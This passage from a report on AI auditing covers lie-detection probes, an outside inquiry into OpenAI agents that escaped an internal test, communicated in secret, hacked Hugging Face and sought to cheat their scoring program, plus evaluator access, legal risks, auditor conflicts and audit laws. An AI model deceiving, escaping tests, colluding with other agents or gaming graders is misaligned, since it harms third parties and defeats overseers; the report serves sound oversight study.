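The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training, such as a model denying knowledge of something when a user stated a harmful purpose, or contradicting an earlier description of itself. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. When models changed an answer under pressure, the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing.

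More data often made the scores on new lies slightly worse, and more access did the same for some kinds of lie. The probes may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which would explain why they failed when the models had no such instruction. An auditor who looks inside a model and detects no lies has therefore shown little unless the detector works on the kind of lie at issue.

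### From small classifiers to real audits

The classifiers in the first two tasks took five numbers as input and had fewer than 1,000 parameters, while the probes had up to 200,000. Nobody could audit a leading language model with a probe 200 times its size. The measure of computing power is also artificial, since real auditors spend much of their computing power running the audited model and reading its answers.

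The probe had another advantage over real auditors. For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained it on 1,155 similar models whose true gaps they had already measured, whereas a real auditor usually has one model and doesn't know its true gap. Goyal and colleagues say their method is for researchers in controlled conditions, and that a better-designed audit might do more with the same resources.

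The probe in the falsification test had to rely on what the developer reported. This made the test too hard, because a real auditor could compare those reports with answers from ordinary customer accounts. But the test was also too easy in that the simulated developer did not try to falsify the activations as well. Goyal and colleagues expect falsifying activations to be more difficult than changing a decision, but they did not test this.

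The reasons behind the first two results should apply to larger systems, though the exact numbers will not. Anyone with enough answers from a system can estimate unequal outcomes, and a decision by itself is not proof of which input produced it. The lie detection results come from real language models, but they were measured on benchmark transcripts rather than ordinary use.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify how many queries and how much computing power auditors get, as well as their access. For a bias audit, a regulator might gain more by requiring generous query limits than by entering a long dispute over access to the weights. The experiment did not include training data, internal documents or deployment logs, so it cannot show how much access an auditor needs to trace a fault to a decision.

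### The Hugging Face inquiry

Auditors have usually had much less access than the experiment's probes used. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of leading AI systems had no more access than ordinary users. The paper estimates that even a limited audit, which takes a few weeks to a few months and relies heavily on the company's statements, would cost $300,000 to $600,000.

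OpenAI gave outsiders more information than that after its agents escaped an internal test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators found and the terms they worked under. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment.

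| What the team had | What it lacked |
|---|---|
| About 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning | Any way to query the main model |
| About 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board | Direct access to data on OpenAI's systems |
| Detailed conversations with nine researchers | Permission to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response |
| About $400,000 worth of free AI use for the analysis | The final say over what non-public information it could publish |

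The transcripts and messages revealed details that no outsider could have learned by querying a public model. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat the program they believed would score them.

The findings also depended on how OpenAI selected the evidence. The team first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice. On the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues say the return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise their report. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that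 had written them. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

An agreement of 29 July limited the inquiry to seven questions: which models took part, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

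Those exclusions made it harder to hold OpenAI to account. One researcher told the team that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. The team could not investigate this possible link between the breach and a decision by OpenAI, so the inquiry explains what the agents did much better than why OpenAI had built agents that would do it.

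The team could not query the main model, so it could not test whether different instructions would have prevented the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers could not query the model either. This makes the restriction look less like an attempt to hide something, but the evidence is still missing.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The team could say whether the removals were important, and it wrote that only the ones it had marked were. One of these concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, so readers know that the report lacks important information on a subject central to responsibility, but they don't know what that information is.

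The team also had only six days to study the material. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the team used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read them. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found several errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them, though they saw no case of it lying. They could not have covered so much material in that time without AI, but a longer inquiry could have checked more of it by hand.

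### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators with the same access as employees. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, responded with a list of conditions, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The forum asked for the same systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors, as well as access to the board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation.

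The companies have so far given different amounts of access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised.

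Access is less useful to the public if the auditor cannot report what it finds. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although their chief executives had publicly endorsed editorial independence. A person familiar with earlier dealings with the companies said that some of the information they consider secret can be needed to judge a model's risk. The passage on training that was removed from the Hugging Face report fits that description.

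Access also remains voluntary. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). At about the same time, Anthropic promised a different institute wide-ranging access. A company that chooses its evaluators can leave out those it expects to be most critical.

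### Legal risks for uncommissioned auditors

Auditors whom a company hasn't invited can use only what is publicly available, and the company's terms of service may forbid their methods. These terms commonly ban automated data collection, false account details and attempts to get around safeguards, so an auditor who poses as a 13-year-old may break at least one of them. The company can then sue or close the account, which may end the test.

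Some companies have used anti-hacking laws or civil suits to stop outsiders from gathering data, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), which presents the views of audit researcher Deborah Raji. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bans unauthorised access to computers, and researchers feared that breaking a website's terms might count as a crime under it.

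Christian Sandvig and other researchers challenged the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because they wanted to test job sites with fictitious applicants. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the law. In 2022 the US Justice Department also said that creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing websites would not by itself justify federal charges. This policy reduces the risk of prosecution, but a later administration could change it, and it does not stop companies from suing.

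In 2023, the social media company X brought such a suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later tested ChatGPT. X accused the group of collecting posts in breach of X's terms and blamed its reports for lost advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. A university or a large charity might be able to afford such a defence, but a freelance journalist might drop the project when first threatened with legal action.

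A company can also stop research without going to court. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. Donated data can raise privacy problems when it includes other people's posts, but disabling the accounts also removed an independent check on the company's records.

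The EU's Digital Services Act lets some researchers apply for data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator and must show independence from commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and protect the data. The project must also help to understand or reduce risks to society, such as harm to children. If the regulator approves, it requests the data from the company, which can ask the regulator to change the request to protect security or trade secrets.

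This route to non-public data opened in October 2025, but it has limits for AI audits. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, which excludes most journalists. Some non-profit groups can use a separate provision for publicly accessible data. A chatbot or model is covered only if it is part of a designated platform or search engine. The right to request data does not authorise other methods, such as opening false accounts.

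Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed broader protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). AI companies would promise not to sue researchers who test their products in good faith and follow rules for disclosing faults, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* also supports a legal safe harbour, provided that auditors follow established good practice and people harmed by misconduct can still seek compensation.

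A developer's promise would cover only its own legal claims against an auditor. It would not bind a prosecutor, or a third party whose personal data the auditor had collected. An auditor who handled illegal images would therefore still need protection in law.

Under Raji's proposal, an independent oversight board would certify auditors, and a US regulator would obtain company data for them. Stanford HAI suggests the Federal Trade Commission, which can already demand information from companies. Certification would give regulators a reason to trust an auditor with sensitive records. But if legal protection depended on certification, journalists and small community groups could be left unprotected, even though they are often the first to hear from people a system has harmed.

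## Who chooses, pays and oversees the auditor

Most outsiders who get inside access to an AI company are invited by the company. The company also usually pays them, and it often sets the questions and decides what they may publish. Even the unpaid investigators of the Hugging Face breach worked within limits that OpenAI set.

### The conflict of interest

The public, customers and regulators want an auditor to report serious faults, but the company that hires the auditor would usually prefer a favourable report. Suppose a firm earns $500,000 a year from auditing a developer and expects to keep the work for five more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 20 percentage points, it costs the firm an expected $500,000. The firm can reduce that risk without lying, by wording a finding gently, accepting a doubtful explanation or leaving a difficult test for next year.

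Choosing the auditor gives the company a further advantage. Suppose 40% of qualified auditors would give a borderline system a favourable report. A company that consults three of them before hiring has a 78% chance of finding at least one who would, even if all three are honest.

A developer may also control how an audit's findings become public. Raji and colleagues cite HireVue, a recruitment software company that hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its tools and then managed the release of the findings. In-house auditors can be in an even weaker position. According to Raji and colleagues, Google dismissed researchers on its AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, and Facebook reportedly suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Google disputed part of this, saying that one of the researchers, Timnit Gebru, had resigned.

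Finance has the same conflict, since listed companies choose and pay their auditors. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for providing it with other services. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor and banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors' work and can punish them. The company still pays the auditor, but it has much less freedom to reward a lenient one.

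Supply-chain audits, in which inspectors check factories for unsafe or illegal working conditions, have fewer such protections. *Monitoring the Monitors*, a study of nearly 17,000 of these audits by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did. The conflict of interest would predict this result, but the comparison does not prove that payment was the cause, because factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways.

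Some technologists see audits of environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting as a model for AI. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, for example, suggested in 2021 that similar outside watchdogs might work better than regulation. Raji and colleagues see ESG as a warning. It covers everything from global warming to executive pay, and its standards can be so general that certification is little evidence of how a company behaves. "AI ethics" is about as broad, so audits of it could become equally uninformative.

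### Audit-washing

Audit-washing is the use of a weak or narrow audit to give an unwarranted impression of safety or fairness. This can happen even if the auditor says nothing false. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu examined the practice in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), a paper for the German Marshall Fund.

A chatbot company hires an auditor to check whether its filter blocks requests for dangerous instructions in English. The auditor correctly reports that it blocks 99% of them. The company then announces that an independent audit has found its safeguards 99% effective. But 40% of such requests are in other languages, and the filter blocks only 70% of those. Overall it blocks 0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 70%, or about 87%, of dangerous requests. About 13 in 100 get through, rather than the 1 in 100 that the announcement implies.

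HireVue's announcement had a similar problem. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who read ORCAA's report, wrote in 2021 that it covered only one use of the company's assessments. It did not examine the facial analysis that critics had attacked, so it could not support a conclusion about HireVue's products in general.

A company can also apply a respected test to a question that isn't the main concern about its product. The face-recognition company Clearview AI used a method from the American Civil Liberties Union to claim that it was "100% accurate across all demographic groups". Raji and colleagues point out that this did not address the legal actions over how Clearview had obtained its photographs of faces. They also report criticism of Twitter, Facebook and HireVue for concentrating on fairness, which is relatively easy to measure, and drawing attention away from privacy, misinformation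 and whether the product works at all.

A narrow audit can still be good. Obermeyer and colleagues learned a great deal by examining a single health score. A narrow scope is a problem when the company chooses it because it expects a good result there, or when its announcement omits the audit's limits. An auditor can prevent some of this by insisting that every public summary state what the audit did not cover.

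### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, was one of the first laws to require audits of hiring software. An employer or employment agency may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

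The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. An ordinary audit fee does not count as a financial interest, so the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor. The audit consists mostly of calculating selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not require these calculations for age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

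Employers also have much discretion over whether the law covers them. The city's rules apply to a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The manager in the invented retail chain interviewed whoever ranked highest, so the chain would need an audit. It would not need one if its managers said they gave the ranking and their own reading of the CVs equal weight, even if they nearly always followed the ranking.

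For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the rules, or may have ignored them. An employer with a poor audit result also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, since a published report could help rejected applicants to sue.

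Readers may learn little about an employer even from a published audit, because the rules let auditors pool data from several employers. Suppose a large company's tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, while a small company using the same tool selects 50 of 100 men and only 25 of 100 women. The pooled impact ratio is 0.94. The small company's own ratio is 0.5, but it can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its data.

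The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about these tools, operators misdirected 75% of them. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

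Relying on complaints was unlikely to work well, because few applicants know that software ranked them, let alone that an audit is missing. The city could enforce the law better by asking randomly selected employers which tools they use and requiring written reasons from any that claim to be exempt.

### Article 37 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union has a much more demanding system for the largest online platforms and search engines. Once the European Commission has designated a service, Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the company to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audits cover AI where the service uses it, for example to recommend videos or remove posts.

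The auditor checks the service against the Act's own duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to children or to elections, and against any codes of conduct it has joined. The Act allows the company to choose its auditor but restricts the relationship:

- the auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards;
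- it may not audit the same company under this article for more than ten years in a row;
- its fee may not depend on the result.

The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't and what it will do instead. The regulators receive the full report. The company must publish a version within three months of receiving the report, and may leave out confidential material if it gives the regulators its reasons. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Act, but a negative audit opinion does not by itself lead to a fine.

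The first reports appeared in late 2024, most of them by the large accounting firms. These firms know how to check whether a company followed a procedure. Judging whether a platform has done enough to reduce a risk to teenagers' mental health is harder, because the Act does not say how much is enough. Under the Commission's rules, the platform tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to measure its own compliance. The auditor can reject them, but has little else to go by at first. The same rules make the overall opinion negative if the platform fails on any duty. A platform with one lapse therefore gets the same overall opinion as one with 20, and readers have to go through the individual conclusions, often over hundreds of pages, to tell them apart.

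### The White House accord

The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" of 29 September 2026 covers its six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business is xAI. Other developers, including Microsoft and Amazon, have made no such promise. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its call for "four layers of controls and audits". Under this system, a company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives all their reports.

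The outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Each company currently decides what is intended, so one that meant its monitoring to sample 1% of its agents' actions could pass by doing just that. Mascellino reports that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly and set common standards, which could eventually give auditors something firmer to test against.

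The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance, according to Stan. On this schedule, the auditors may start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit, and the committee may meet before any auditor has finished.

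The White House has also changed its description of the auditor's job. Its December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes the companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model for danger requires different staff and access from checking whether a company's controls work, and a company could choose whichever interpretation suits it.

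None of the four layers calls for publication, and the government announced no means of enforcement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard and in many ways a positive step. It is better than no agreement. Its board committee resembles the one that Sarbanes-Oxley requires, and members who read an alarming report can't easily claim later that they didn't know. But the accord doesn't say who hires the auditor, a job Sarbanes-Oxley gives to the committee, so the executives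 whose controls are under review could choose the auditor themselves.

Auditors have been among the accord's more specific critics, and they have a commercial interest in its details. Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells AI audits, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and an auditor could have helped to design the controls it reviews. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor calls for rules partly to protect careful firms from competitors who undercut them. Strict rules would bring such firms business and keep rivals out. Their description of the gaps nonetheless matches the accord's text.

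| | Local Law 144 | Article 37 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | New York City employers whose hiring tool carries the most weight | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Six companies, voluntarily |
| Standard | Set calculations with no pass mark | Duties in the Act and codes of conduct | Controls "operating as intended" |
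| Who does the audit | Auditor hired by the employer or vendor | Auditor hired by the platform, with limits on other work, tenure and fees | Auditor or evaluator hired by the company; independence undefined |
| Who sees the result | The public, in summary | Regulators in full; the public without confidential parts | A committee of the company's board |
| What happens on failure | Nothing for a bad ratio; fines of up to $1,500 a violation for a missing audit or notice | A response within a month; fines of up to 6% of turnover if the Commission finds a breach | The company is expected to fix the problem; no penalty |

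In all three systems, the audited organisation can choose its auditor. Article 37 does the most to limit the resulting conflict of interest and is the only one under which a regulator automatically receives the full report.

### The companies' case for commissioned audits

The companies' best argument for commissioning their own audits is that it gives auditors more access. An auditor they haven't commissioned can test products on sale but can't examine an unreleased model, read incident reports or interview staff. The Hugging Face inquiry, for example, depended on records that only OpenAI had. A company is also more likely to be frank with people it trusts.

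Another argument is confidentiality, since a contract can forbid an auditor to reveal trade secrets or to describe a weakness before the company has fixed it. *Frontier AI Auditing* criticizes companies that check their own work, but accepts that many safety details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. It expects private auditors to do most of the work because governments may lack the technical skill and speed.

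Letting developers choose the auditor is also faster. A company about to release a model can't wait months for a public body to appoint someone, but it can start at once with a capable team it already knows. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare.

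Fast audits have often suited the company's schedule better than the auditor's. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Researchers often share a single connection with a cap on queries, so they run out before they can complete a large test. A company that cites speed as a reason to choose its own auditor should at least give that auditor enough time.

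These are good arguments for deep access, secrecy agreements and a standing group of qualified auditors, but much weaker ones for letting the company choose its auditor from that group. A regulator could assign an auditor from an approved list months before a planned release, with the same access and confidentiality terms. A company might be less frank with an auditor it did not pick, but a legal duty to answer questions, with penalties for misleading the auditor, would make up for some of that.

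### Proposed remedies

The most popular proposal is to accredit auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends several tiers of certification, with endorsements for specialities such as security, and a way to hold poor auditors to account. It also recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. Some of its co-authors work for organisations that assess or certify AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, so they too have a stake in the outcome.

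Accreditation would exclude plainly unqualified auditors, but it would not remove the conflict of interest, because an accredited firm still wants to keep its clients. It can also favour large firms that can handle the paperwork over a small group that knows more about a particular harm. It may also be too early to settle what a competent AI auditor has to know. Desai argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, but that neither background is enough for every part of an AI audit. Demanding requirements would also raise prices, perhaps beyond what smaller developers can pay.

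An oversight board would go further by checking the auditors' work. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. The PCAOB's record shows both the need for such a body and its limits. In about 39% of the company audits it inspected in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB picks many audits because they look risky, so the share among all audits is probably lower. Still, two decades of inspections have not made auditors reliably thorough. Accountants also agree on what a balance sheet should contain, whereas a board for AI would have fewer settled rules to enforce.

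The remedy with the best evidence is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant hired and paid the audit firm that measured its pollution. For a random half of the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

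Under the old system, auditors typically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then polluted less. Because the researchers changed how auditors were assigned and paid and introduced repeat measurements all at once, the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than the quality of a company's safety decisions. Even so, controlled tests of this question are rare in any field, and the effect was large.

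A small levy on the leading AI companies could cover a limited audit of each one every year. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts the cost of a limited audit at up to $600,000, so auditing all six signatories would cost at most $3.6 million a year. Finding enough skilled auditors is the harder problem, because random assignment works only if every firm on the list can do the job, and there may be too few that can.

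Public bodies can also miss problems. Raji and colleagues note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which regularly tests face-recognition software, did not measure differences between demographic groups until after *Gender Shades*. When it did, it found Asian and African American people up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men. The agency had not checked earlier even though it had no fee at stake, so assigned auditors should not replace the journalists, academics and charities who work uncommissioned.

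Requiring publication would let outsiders judge the audit. Companies object that reports could expose trade secrets or help attackers, and auditors who expect publication may write more cautiously. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving the full report to the board and in some cases to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. It also recommends that each conclusion state its assumptions and lapse when they stop being true, for example after a major change to the model. These proposals are sensible, but the auditor, not the company, should decide whether the public version fairly represents the full report. New York's experience suggests that companies should also have to publish any claim to be exempt, so that outsiders can tell whether a company with no published audit is claiming an exemption or failing to comply.

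Finally, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What it means | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on the company's information and mainly assesses particular systems | The best current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public access, less reliance on the company's word, and a wider look at the organisation | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
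| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels would make some audit-washing harder, since a company could not present a few weeks of testing as a thorough inspection. But they could also create a new form of it, because customers who see "AAL-2" in an advertisement may well take it for a safety grade. A level describes only the strength of the evidence, so an AAL-2 audit may find that a company is dangerously careless. A short statement of the verdict, scope and level together would be much harder to misuse.

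### Bills in Congress and the states

Most of these remedies need a law to be binding, and in early December 2026 no federal law required the leading developers to be audited. President Trump opposes such legislation, and at the end of September Duball described Congress as at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made the chamber's earlier AI recommendations obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

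In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, an opinion article in an accounting trade publication, Germer (2026) calls the proposed FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but says it lacks truly independent verification and records that companies make at the time of their decisions. The point about records is a good one, because an auditor who arrives after an incident can't easily reconstruct what managers knew beforehand unless somebody wrote it down. Any bill not passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again.

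California's legislature has come closest to requiring audits. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it. A draft of SB 53, the incident-reporting law of 2025, would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The law that passed requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model's catastrophic risks, and a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

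Governments could get some audits without a new regulatory law by making them a condition of public contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends this, with stricter terms for uses such as health and defence. It would reach only companies that want the contracts, but it would let a government set the scope, insist on an independent auditor and read the full report.

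## What follows from an audit's findings

An audit's findings change something only if someone acts on them. The developer may correct the system, a curator may withdraw a dataset, or a court or regulator may step in, but often nothing happens. Birhane and colleagues studied the effects of audits across academic research and six other domains, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors sought.

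### A survey of 341 studies

The survey covers 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022. Birhane and colleagues went through the proceedings of several conferences by hand and searched two larger collections for titles with words such as "audit", "bias" and "fairness". They also read reports and websites from journalism, civil society, government, law firms, consultancies and companies that had published audits of themselves. They recorded the auditors' reasons and methods, and any documented changes that followed.

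Many academic authors hardly seem to aim for accountability. The word appears in 9% of the abstracts of dataset audits, compared with 39% for "bias". It appears in 14% of the abstracts of product and model audits and 33% of those of ecosystem audits, though the last figure represents five of only 15 abstracts. Counting words is a crude measure, since authors can demand that a company fix a fault without using the word "accountability".

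The effects of the academic audits were often unclear. Audits from other domains had more visible results.

| Who did the audit | An example of what followed |
|---|---|
| Journalists | A US government settlement made Facebook stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements |
| Civil society groups | A court stopped an algorithm's cuts to welfare for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho |
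| Law firms | The UK authorities dropped an algorithm for grading school-leavers |
| Government bodies | The UK's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data |
| Consultancies | HireVue stopped analysing applicants' faces |

It is hard to say how much the audit contributed in each case. HireVue acted only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. In the case of the grading algorithm, students had protested in the streets.

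According to Birhane and colleagues, how auditors frame and communicate an audit matters more than the details of measurement. Effective auditors named a specific company or system, said what they wanted it to do, worked with the people affected and publicised the results. The audit's timing and the type of auditor mattered less. This is consistent with evidence that paid auditors tend to be lenient, because a lenient report can also lead to changes.

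The advice is plausible, but the survey cannot show that following it makes audits succeed. For the non-academic sample, the researchers chose prominent organisations, such as ProPublica and the American Civil Liberties Union, and did not compare them with similar auditors whose work had no effect. They counted press coverage as an impact, which makes success look more common. The academic sample leaves out journals such as *Science*, so it misses the audit of the hospital risk score, one of the clearest cases of a developer responding to an audit.

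### The companies named in Gender Shades

The best-documented correction followed *Gender Shades*, the 2018 audit of face-analysis software. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini reported repeating the test in August 2018 with the same photographs, which no company had received. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | August 2018 |
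|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The auditors sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before the press reported them. IBM released a new version after 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ after about 190. Each new version improved most on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini argue that naming several rivals at once helped, because a company that did nothing would look worse than competitors that had fixed the problem.

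The low error rates at Microsoft and Face++ suggest that naming companies works, but the comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weak evidence for it. Nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. The researchers also picked Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed *Gender Shades*, rather than choosing companies at random. Kairos knew about the problem and still misclassified more than one in five darker-skinned women. Perhaps knowing about a fault puts less pressure on a company than public criticism does, or perhaps Kairos needed more time. Buolamwini was also measuring the effect of an audit she had co-written.

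A company is more likely to correct a fault when the correction is easy. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's software for cropping pictures often favoured white faces over Black ones. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how Twitter published the algorithm, held a contest for outsiders to find biases in it, and stopped using it for most previews. Twitter could show the whole picture instead, but a company whose main product has a similar fault has no such easy fix.

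Corrections seldom help the people a system has already harmed. One exception involved the algorithm that the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used to choose students for fraud checks. After outside audits showed that it discriminated, the Dutch government set aside €61 million in 2024 to repay students. DUO had made the decisions itself and kept records of them, so the government could work out whom to repay. By contrast, the makers of face-analysis software usually don't know whom their customers' systems have misidentified.

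### 80 Million Tiny Images

A curator who cannot correct a dataset may withdraw it. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built 80 Million Tiny Images in the 2000s by searching the web for tens of thousands of English nouns and shrinking the pictures to 32 pixels square. In 2020, Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that the nouns included racist and sexist slurs, which the dataset used as labels. The curators withdrew the dataset and asked researchers to delete their copies, explaining that the pictures were too small and too numerous to check by hand.

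In their survey, Birhane and colleagues cite the withdrawal as an example of a dataset audit with a clear effect, though Birhane also co-wrote the audit. The curators handled the withdrawal better than those of the face datasets MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, whose official web pages disappeared without a proper explanation. But the withdrawal could not remove copies that people had already downloaded or change models already trained on the data.

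One derivative, CIFAR-10, is still a standard benchmark. It contains 60,000 of the pictures, which people sorted by hand into ten harmless categories such as ships and frogs. It therefore does not include the slurs, and its continued use is much less worrying than that of a copied face dataset.

The curators also lost little by withdrawing the dataset, because it was more than ten years old and researchers had better ones. LAION gave up more when it withdrew LAION-5B, but it released a cleaned version eight months later. A company that earns money from a product has a much stronger reason to keep it available, so auditors often need a court or a regulator to act.

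### The lawsuits over ChatGPT and Grok

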